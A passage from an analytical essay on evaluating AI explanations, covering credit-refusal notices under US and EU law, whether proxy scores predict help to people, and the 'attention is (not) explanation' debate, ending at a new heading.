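Shanklin and colleagues express this procedure as a faithfulness specification. Their specification replaces groups of the applicant's factors with reference values and measures how far the risk score falls for each group. It then correlates these falls with the share of the notice's named factors that each group contains, weighting the groups with weights from the SHAP calculation. A notice does well if the risk score falls most when the replaced group contains many of the factors the notice names. For notices of a fixed length, this gives exactly the same ranking as the bank's procedure.

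### What the credit setting supports

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be an applicant who only just qualified, and the lending setting supports this choice more than any other. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. This reference also suits the notice's educational purpose, because applicants want to know what they lacked, not how they differ from the bank's best customers. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

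But being close to the threshold isn't enough. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 4, savings of 2 and two missed payments scores exactly 4 and just qualifies. So does one with an income of 3, savings of 1 and one missed payment. The refused applicant has less income and savings than the first, but differs from the second only by a missed payment.

The CFPB accepts methods that compare the applicant with an average rather than with one person. One method finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues cite this as support for a reference near the threshold. But the CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused, which need not be related to the standard for approval.

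The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose the 140 possible combinations of whole-number values in the loan example are equally common. The table expresses each factor as the points it adds to the score, and the group that just passed is the people who score exactly 4.

| | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Furthest below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 6 | 1 | −6 | |
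| Average of people who just passed | 7 | 1.5 | −4.5 | Missed payments, by 1.5 |
| Average of all applicants | 6 | 1.5 | −6 | Savings, by 0.5 |

Savings is a poor reason to give this applicant, because saving more couldn't have reversed the refusal. The comparison with people who just passed is more useful, which supports Shanklin and colleagues' choice. But that support rests on the purpose of the notice, since the CFPB permits either method.

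How to treat factors that work together is less clear. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The bank's procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

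Ranking factors by what each would change alone can miss factors that matter jointly. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor scores zero and the notice could omit both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle how to rank the factors. A lender that uses SHAP, which divides a joint effect among the factors, has to explain why that division should decide which reasons come first and how the resulting notice still helps applicants find important errors.

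They also leave the assessment and the combination for later work. The case study therefore supports one choice within one of the three parts of a specification, which is useful progress but does not come close to showing that the setting determines a measure.

### The present US rules

The duty to give reasons remains in force, although the rules around it have changed. In 2022, the CFPB issued guidance stating that the duty applies fully to decisions by complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the statute and the official interpretation they rely on did not change.

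In April 2026 the CFPB published a larger revision of Regulation B, which took effect on July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that harmed a protected group. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the notices, and intentional discrimination is still banned.

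Two lawsuits challenge the revision. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026 but didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* gives January 12, 2027 as the last date for written arguments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the other suit on October 29, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) describes the complaint as targeting the same three changes. Perera (2026) reported on November 12, in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, that the CFPB was urging the Washington judge to uphold the revision. Whoever wins, lenders will probably still have to state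 their principal reasons accurately.

### Duties to explain in the EU

EU law leads to a different kind of explanation for a similar decision. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data-protection law lets people subject to such decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

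The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

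The ruling narrows the loophole that Palacio and colleagues saw in the ambiguous "right to an explanation" by requiring explanations to be both faithful and understandable. The court suggests something close to a counterfactual, whose faithfulness is easy to test, as with the income figure of 4.5 in the loan example. Measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness as well would add little.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess an individual's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

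Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and, for some systems, August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its start date may formally still be August 2026. But it depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so applicants probably can't count on it before December 2, 2027.

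| | What the applicant must receive | Possible answer for the refused applicant | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Principal reasons among the factors actually scored | Missed payments and income | Open: depends on the reference and on how the lender shares out joint effects |
| EU data-protection law after C-203/22 | An understandable account of how the lender used the data | An income of 4.5 would have been enough | Run the model with the changed data |
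| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The formula made the decision, mainly on missed payments and income | Open: "main elements" raises the same question as "principal reasons" |

The setting narrows the choice of measure most when it specifies what the explanation must state. If the explanation must state how different data would have changed the output, the obvious test is to change the data and rerun the model. A list of "principal" or "main" factors has no obvious test, because somebody has to decide what makes one factor more important than another.

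### What would show that a setting can settle the choice

Shanklin and colleagues reached their conclusions about credit notices by argument, and nobody has shown that other people would reach the same ones. Researchers could test this by giving the rules, the form of the notice and its purposes to several independent groups, such as lenders, consumer advocates and regulators. Each group would write a specification of the comparisons, the assessment and the combination before seeing any results. The researchers would then apply every specification to the same refused applicants.

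The groups could choose different formulas, as long as the formulas gave the same reasons for nearly everyone. The loan example shows how to count this agreement. The lender refuses 88 of the 140 possible applicants. The two methods that the CFPB accepts give the same leading reason for 78 of them and different leading reasons for 2, including the applicant in the running example. For the other 8, one of the methods produces a tie or finds no factor below average. The choice of method therefore rarely matters for the lender's formula, but it could matter more often for a model whose factors interact, a case that Shanklin and colleagues found the law doesn't address.

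Agreement between the groups would count as evidence only if it resulted from the setting. The groups might agree because they all knew SHAP, so researchers should also give them a second setting with different requirements, such as the EU court's, and check that their choices change. If groups with the same rules and purposes kept naming different reasons for many applicants, the setting would not be enough to determine the method. A regulator would then have to choose one, or accept that two lenders with the same model can lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

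## Whether explanation scores predict help to people

An accurate explanation can satisfy the law without helping an applicant decide what to do next. Researchers usually evaluate explanations with proxy scores, which are computed automatically and used instead of testing the explanations on people. A computer can score thousands of explanations overnight, while a study with people takes weeks. Saving that time is worthwhile only if explanations with better scores also help people more.

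### Task-grounded objective evaluation

In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a condition for trusting a proxy score, which they call task-grounded objective evaluation. A team names a task that people do with an explanation, such as debugging a model, and treats each score as a hypothesis about what helps people do that task. For example, people might find more faults when explanations are stable, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. The team tests the hypothesis with people, and the score counts as a proxy only if it tracks their performance. The team can then use the score to compare further explanations with less effort.

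Researchers more often assume that stability or brevity is good in every setting. Moshkovitz and colleagues see validated scores as a cheaper complement to tests with people, so they would still run some of those tests.

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' questionnaire, 35.3% of practitioners had used quantitative measures to check explanations and 11.8% had run user studies. They conclude that practitioners ignore the scores because nobody has shown that the scores matter for real work. That reason is plausible, but the answers don't establish it. They also cite several projects as steps toward the proposal, but they don't name a score that has passed the test.

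### How people use explanations

Data scientists can misread explanations that are mathematically sound. In a 2020 study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

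The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. One participant saw the spike and decided that it "makes sense". The questions covered six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Each saw charts from one tool, either correct or manipulated so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw manipulated charts had less confidence in the model than those who saw correct ones, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model about as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment.

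This study shows that people misuse the tools, but it can't show whether either tool is better than no tool, because every group had one. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, but the tools explained different models and drew different charts, so the cause is unclear. SHAP's scores had the same mathematical properties whether or not people read them correctly, so a test of those properties would have missed the problem.

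*HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing explanations of image classifications with people, evaluated four methods with nearly 1,000 participants. GradCAM makes heatmaps, BagNet classifies an image from small patches, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with learned examples. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and people couldn't use the explanations to tell which predictions were correct.

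*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which produces unreliable answers. It adds that HIVE grouped the learned examples by class and hid the numbers showing how strongly each one matched, although many part-prototype models work differently. The criticism is fair, although the paper proposes a rival test. Weak results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may partly reflect how HIVE presented those models, but this doesn't explain the results for GradCAM and BagNet.

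More recent experiments test explanations written by language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines how such explanations affect reliance. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite it for their exception to the faithfulness requirement. When people must decide whether to rely on an answer, a good explanation makes them rely on right answers more than on wrong ones.

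*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Average accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and decisions took longer. A proxy score that rewarded convincing text would have favoured these explanations.

### The average effect on decisions

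*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. The studies measured how often people chose correctly in classification tasks. Haag expresses each effect in standard deviations, which allows comparison between tasks of different difficulty.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
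| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution, against AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples, against AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, against AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit came from the AI's predictions. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would have added about one point. Even that may be too high, because the studies at high risk of bias reported the largest gains (0.28). The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that attributions work better than counterfactuals.

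These averages may not apply to the refused loan applicant. Haag excluded studies in which people predict what a model will do, and the applicant has to do something very similar. An average near zero can also include tasks in which explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, on detecting deceptive text, it found that all three explanations tested helped people. In the other, on judging the sentiment of a text, people improved little.

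The reanalysis suggests why. It estimates how much information about the right answer an explanation adds beyond what people's own judgements already contain. For sentiment, the explanations added so little that even someone who used them perfectly would hardly have improved. This estimate is therefore a promising proxy score, although people may not use all the information an explanation adds.

### Scores compared with ratings

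Studies that check proxy scores against people have mostly used people's ratings of explanations, not their performance on a task. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) identified only a few such studies, all of which indicated weak correlations. One of them compared automatic measures of text quality with crowd workers' ratings of free-text explanations for answers about images.

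The most detailed recent test, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), generated counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and predict heart disease. 167 people recruited online rated 85 counterfactuals on five questions, such as whether the explanation was understandable and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality rating and compared it with seven automatic scores, including the number of features changed, the size of the change and the distance to real examples in the training data.

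Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the seven scores had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1 with the quality rating. The seventh, the "trust score", had a correlation of 0.31. It measures whether the changed input lies closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

The correlations between scores and ratings also varied by dataset. For mushrooms, several were negative, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, most were positive, and for heart disease, none was statistically significant. A score's success on mushrooms would therefore have been little reason to expect it to work on heart disease.

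Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven scores. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, their best type of model explained 7% of the variation on average. The best single combination explained 33%, which is probably too high because it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Even with all 85 explanations combined, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.31 runs from about 0.10 to 0.49. A strong general link is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

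The direction of the correlations is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. They conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but if they used the answers as collected, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more and larger changes. Reversing the scale wouldn't affect the strength of the correlations, but designers shouldn't rely on their signs until someone has checked how the answers were coded.

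Even a score that predicted ratings well might not predict performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested this with an AI that judged the fat content of meals. In its simplified task, people used explanations to predict the AI's output. Its hypotheses were that results from such tasks may not carry over to real decisions, and that trust and preference may not predict how well a person and an AI perform together. The conclusion, given in the title, is that both kinds of evidence can mislead.

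### A benchmark for the refused applicant

A team that wants to validate a proxy score for explanations of loan refusals needs a task with a right answer. Participants could see the file of a refused applicant, who has an income of 3, savings of 1 and 2 missed payments. They would learn that the applicant scored 1 and needed 4, but not how the score was calculated. They would then choose one of four plans, knowing that only one would lead to approval.

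| Plan | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A. Raise savings to 3 | 6 + 3 − 6 = 3 | Refuse |
| B. Raise income to 3.5 and savings to 2 | 7 + 2 − 6 = 3 | Refuse |
| C. Raise income to 5 | 10 + 1 − 6 = 5 | Approve |
| D. Wait until one missed payment drops off the record, spending all savings meanwhile | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 | Refuse |

The team randomly assigns people to see an explanation or only the refusal, and counts how many in each group choose the right plan. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but some people will expect income to matter a lot, so suppose 40% choose correctly without an explanation. The team decides an explanation is worth having if it raises that share to 55%.

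The team calculates the size of each group using the two shares and two standard values from the normal distribution. These values are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225 ≈ 170

The team therefore needs about 170 people in each group, or 340 in total. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 45%, would require about 1,530 people in each group, nine times as many. The average effect in Haag's meta-analysis was small, so a team should have a good reason for expecting a 15-point improvement.

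The benchmark also needs many different files. If raising income were always the right plan, people could learn the answer without understanding the explanation. Some files should include an income rise that is too small, such as a rise to 4 when 4.5 is needed. In others, the right answer should involve savings or missed payments.

### What a proxy would have to predict

If the attribution, the counterfactual and the sufficient reason all got the top faithfulness score, we couldn't use that score to predict which one would help people choose a plan.

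A score based on the task could predict how much an explanation helps people. The team could calculate how often an imagined reader would choose correctly by eliminating every plan the explanation rules out and guessing among the rest. The result depends on whether this reader does any arithmetic.

| What the reader sees | Success without arithmetic | Success with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 25% | 25% |
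| Sufficient reason: income and missed payments guarantee refusal whatever the savings | 33% | 33% |
| Feature attribution, with the reference applicant | 25% | 100% |
| Counterfactual: an income of 4.5 would have been enough | 100% | 100% |

The sufficient reason rules out plan A, which changes only savings, and leaves three plans. The counterfactual identifies plan C, because that plan's income of 5 is more than 4.5.

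The attribution again gives −2 for income, −1 for savings and −6 for missed payments, against a reference applicant with values of 4, 2 and 0. A reader who knows that the formula is a weighted sum can work out that each unit of income adds 2 points, each unit of savings adds 1 and each missed payment subtracts 3. The applicant needs 3 more points, and only plan C provides them. But a reader who only looks for the biggest number will see missed payments and may choose plan D, which fails.

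The two columns are alternative proxy scores for how much an explanation helps people, and the team can't choose between them without testing people. If people given the attribution do no better than people given only the refusal, the score without arithmetic is the better predictor of that help.

Three explanations are too few for a convincing test, because a useless score could rank three items correctly by luck one time in six. The team could create 30 explanation designs by varying the method, the wording and the amount of detail. It would compute each design's proxy score, show the design to 170 new people, and compare the scores with the share of people who chose correctly with each design.

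Even with 30 designs, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, and an observed correlation of 0.8 with one from about 0.6 to 0.9. Each design's result would also have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, so the team couldn't reliably rank designs with similar results.

A high correlation could also come only from differences between types of explanation. Suppose every counterfactual scores high and helps people, while every attribution scores low and doesn't. The score would then correlate strongly with performance but might be useless for choosing between two counterfactuals. The team should therefore also check the correlation within each type.

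### Cost, transfer and overfitting

Liedeker and colleagues paid each participant £2.75 for a session that took a median of 15 minutes. At that rate, comparing one explanation with none would cost £935 for 340 people, before the recruitment platform's fees. Testing 30 designs and a control group would take 5,270 people and cost about £14,500. Cost is therefore a weak reason to skip one simple test with lay people, but a good reason to want a proxy when comparing many designs. Specialists cost more and are harder to recruit. Kaur and colleagues gave each data scientist in their survey a $20 gift card, which would come to $6,800 for 340 people.

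A validated proxy saves money only if the team can reuse it, and a new task may require a new proxy. The counterfactual was best for the applicant, but the loan officer's task calls for the sufficient reason. Liao and colleagues argue in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) that the importance of each evaluation criterion varies with the context of use. For example, Moshkovitz and colleagues say that robustness may matter most for regulatory audits, while speed may matter more for interactive debugging.

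The result can change with the audience even when the task stays the same. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal photographs. People with experience of XAI methods more strongly preferred ProtoPNet, while people without that experience preferred ACE, which looks for concepts in the images. The survey measured preference, not performance, but it is a reason to repeat a validation with the intended audience.

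Developers can also overfit to a score. Stefanowski notes that many methods for generating counterfactuals directly optimise particular measures, and that researchers introducing new methods generally report better results on the measures they chose. Some of those measures conflict, so improving a method's score on one can worsen its score on another.

Suppose the team in the loan example adopts "validity", the share of counterfactuals that reverse the decision, as its proxy. A developer can get a perfect score by recommending the maximum income of 6 whenever that would be enough. For the refused applicant, this recommendation gives 12 + 1 − 6 = 7, so it is valid. But someone who reads "an income of 6 would have been enough" can't tell whether plan C, with an income of 5, would work, so the explanation has become less useful even though its score is still perfect. The team should therefore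 test people again after developers have optimised a score, using files that the developers haven't seen.

### Simulated users

A team could also ask a language model to play the applicant. The team could then test thousands of designs in an afternoon at little cost, and the model could read each explanation's wording, which most automatic scores ignore. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) had already proposed simulations built around a particular use.

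In the loan example, a capable language model given the attribution would probably do the arithmetic and choose plan C. Many people would not, so the simulation would wrongly make the attribution look as helpful as the counterfactual. Instructing the model to act like someone without training might lower its average success, but the model wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes as people. Kaur and colleagues' participants, for instance, made up reasons for a suspicious chart because the tool was popular or the picture looked clear.

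A simulated user is therefore another proxy and needs the same validation. The team should check whether the simulation reproduces the differences between designs, including designs that make people do worse. If people score 40% with the refusal alone and 55% with an explanation, a simulation that gives 48% for both has nearly the right average but shows no benefit from the explanation.

Simulated failures may be more informative than simulated successes. If a capable model can't find the right plan from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and most people will struggle too. The team could use simulation to discard such designs and spend its budget on testing the rest with people.

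### A result that would justify relying on a proxy

The team should test the proxy on the decision it will be used for. Before collecting any data, the team writes down the score and a rule, such as "use the design with the highest score". It then applies the rule to designs and files that played no part in developing the score, and shows new groups of people the refusal alone, the design it chose using the rule, and the design that had done best in earlier tests with people. The groups have to be new because the best of 30 earlier results is partly due to luck.

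A reasonable standard would be to pass the proxy if the design chosen using it beats the refusal alone by at least 15 points, and the 95% interval for its difference from the best design rules out a loss of more than 10 points. With about 770 people per group, each comparison would have a margin of plus or minus 5 points. The three groups would cost about £6,400 at the rate above. The team should also repeat the test with another lender's model, since a score may work only for formulas as simple as this one.

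A proxy that passed both tests would be good enough for choosing among new explanations for refused applicants, provided the models were similar. The team would still need to test the chosen explanation with people before launch, and again if the task or audience changed. If that explanation helped people no more than the refusal alone, the team should drop the proxy, even if it correlated well with people's ratings.

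## Whether studies with different notions can be compared

A team that validates a proxy score learns about its own task. Other teams can build on the result only if it is relevant to what they are studying, and they may mean something else by "explanation". A long dispute over attention, a component of most language models, shows how much of a conflict between studies can come from using the word differently.

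### The case against attention weights

An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a weight. The model takes a weighted average of its numerical representations of the words and bases its output on that average, so a heatmap of the weights looks like an explanation of which words mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether such heatmaps are faithful. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the output. They mainly studied recurrent networks, in which each word's representation also carries information about the words around it.

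They first compared attention with the gradient (how sharply the output responds to a word) and with the change in output when they removed the word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with removal. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were about 0.1. In a simpler model that represents each word separately, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65 on both datasets.

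Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". Moving the weight to "was" gave the same output, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts they found very different weights that gave almost the same output. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them identify the disease.

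A two-word example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents "dull" as −1 and "waste" as −3. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of −1.2, and swapping them changes it to −2.8. But if each representation encodes the whole phrase, both might be −2, and then the average is −2 whatever the weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent networks mix words in roughly this way.

"Attention is not Explanation" concludes that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. It also acknowledges that the gradient isn't a ground truth and that one prediction may have several plausible explanations.

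### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second test. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so a trained model might never produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand. Searching separately for each text also makes the task too easy, because the average film review has 179 words or word fragments to weight and the new weights only have to reproduce one number.

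They ran four tests of their own on classification tasks.

- They forced all weights to be equal. This barely affected performance on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points, to see how much weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less unusual.
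- They trained a complete second model to match the original's outputs with different weights. It succeeded, although its weights usually differed less from the original's than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
- They gave the weights to a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours, and measured how well it classified texts.

The table gives the results of the last test as F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect).

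| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Second model, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights did better than equal weights and the simple model's own weights on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. They were also much more useful than the second model's weights, except on the anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the prediction. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Jain and Wallace's question, because weights can pick out words that are useful for recognising diabetes even if the recurrent model relied on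 other words.

### Which part of the dispute was about facts

Several of the disagreements were factual, and experiments could settle them for the models tested. Both sides accepted that attention correlated weakly with other importance measures in recurrent networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed, as Jain and Wallace had not, that a trained model could reach the same outputs with different attention weights. Attention's contribution to performance depended on the dataset.

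"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree mostly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for an output. If two very different sets of attention weights produce the same output, neither set can identify those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that looking for such sets of weights makes sense for that notion of explanation. But if an explanation only has to be a plausible account, a second account doesn't refute the first, and researchers have to ask people whether either one is plausible. Both titles can be true once the authors state which notion they mean.

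In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research done after these notions were stated and found that whether attention counts as explanation also depends on the task. In one study they describe, Vashishth and colleagues found that changing the attention weights made performance significantly worse when a model processed two texts, as in translation, but that the weights did not explain the model's reasoning when it classified a single text. Other researchers found that attention in newer models follows grammatical structure, which may help explain a model's general behaviour but doesn't explain a single output.

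A later result undermines a point the two sides had agreed on. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods and, according to Bibal and colleagues, found only slight agreement among them. It concluded that researchers shouldn't judge an explanation by its agreement with other methods. Weak correlation with the gradient is therefore weaker evidence against attention than it first seemed.

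Stating the notion of explanation also makes a paper's title less likely to mislead readers. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested how well attention improves people's understanding of a model, although its title sounds like support for Jain and Wallace. Its negative result would not settle whether the weights are faithful, since people can fail to understand a faithful explanation.

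### Three kinds of comparison

What researchers can conclude from two studies depends on whether the studies share a notion, a test or only a task.

| What the studies share | Example | What researchers can conclude | What they can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notion and the test | Two studies correlate attention with the gradient | How large the effect is, and how it varies with the model and data | Whether another test would agree |
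| The notion only | One study correlates attention with the gradient, and another removes highly weighted words | Whether the finding holds up under different tests | An average score |
| The task only | One group of auditors sees attention maps and another sees counterfactuals | Which explanation helps more with this task | Which explanation is more faithful |

When studies use the same notion of explanation and the same test, researchers can pool their results, as Haag did for studies of how accurately people make decisions with explanations. They still have to check that the models and tasks are similar. For example, Vashishth and colleagues got different results for single texts and pairs of texts, so an average would not describe either.

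When studies share a notion but test it differently, agreement between them is more informative than repeating one test. Serrano and Smith, whose work Bibal and colleagues describe, found that removing the words attention ranked highest reversed a model's decision less often than removing the words the gradient ranked highest. Together with the weak correlations, this result strengthens the case that attention is an unreliable guide to the words a model relies on. If the tests had disagreed, researchers would have had to compare the faithfulness specifications behind them before concluding that either test was flawed.

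Studies with different notions can be compared if people use the explanations for the same task. Pruthi and colleagues, whose study is also covered in Bibal and colleagues' review, trained models to rely on gendered words while giving those words little attention. The attention maps misled people into believing the models were unbiased. Suppose auditors have to sort 100 models into biased and unbiased, and half are biased in this way. Researchers could give one group of auditors attention maps and another group counterfactuals that swap "he" and "she", then count how many models each group sorts correctly. The count means the same thing for both groups even though the two kinds of explanation describe different things.

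If studies have no notion, test or task in common, their results can't be combined. Researchers can still describe the methods side by side, as the *XAI Handbook* did for LIME, SHAP and MDNet.

### The senses of "mechanistic"

Before researchers can compare studies they have to find them, and the field's labels can get in the way. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

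- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, which explain how it turns inputs into outputs;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
- any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic;
- any research on interpretability, especially of language models.

A study that finds a correlation between one neuron and positive reviews is mechanistic in the second sense but not in the first. In the third sense, the answer depends on who wrote the study. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide that counted activation patching (copying internal values from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with the technique.

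One account traces the confusion to a split between two research communities. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers had studied the internals of their models since about 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. The mechanistic community began with image models, moved to language models in 2021, and published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. Many NLP researchers didn't know about the mechanistic work, and they later complained that mechanistic papers ignored their research and reinvented their tools.

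Readers who search by label can therefore miss relevant results. For example, earlier researchers found that many probes of a model's activations seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. That problem is relevant to anyone who finds a concept with a sparse autoencoder, because a similar artefact could explain the finding.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence that the communities overlooked each other consists largely of researchers' social media posts. Their account includes no citation counts, so the size of the gap is unknown. They also argue that the division produced the word's several meanings, which suggests that a better definition alone wouldn't make the two groups read each other. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a more optimistic account, in which the clash led to a productive dialogue and both communities re-evaluated their methods.

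### What reviews reveal about comparability

Many papers report little that could be combined with other papers' results. Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed papers that introduce XAI methods and found that one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, such as a few convincing heatmaps. They also list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness and compactness. Readers can use the list to see that two papers measured different properties, but not to decide how much compactness would justify a loss of correctness.

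Another common figure is harder to interpret. Stefanowski reports that a review of 381 XAI papers found that only 5% explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation of methods. He gives no reference for the figure, and the surrounding text cites a 2022 review by Lopes and colleagues. It probably comes from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada, in which case it is weak evidence about research in 2026. Some of the other 95% may also have included evaluations, because a paper can focus on a new method and still test it.

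The reviews are also hard to compare with each other. The 5% refers to papers about evaluation, while the 0.7% and 11% from reviews described earlier refer to papers with human evaluations and papers that claim user studies. These figures can't show whether the field has improved, because they measure different things in different collections of papers.

None of these reviews measures how many papers state their audience, task and claim together. *Position* comes closest, with a survey finding that 76% of papers demonstrated or at least discussed a concrete practical effect. But a paper can discuss cancer diagnosis without saying whether the explanation is for a pathologist or a patient, so the share that state all three could be well below 76%. Measuring that share would require an audit that records audience, task and claim separately.

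### Reporting standards in medicine

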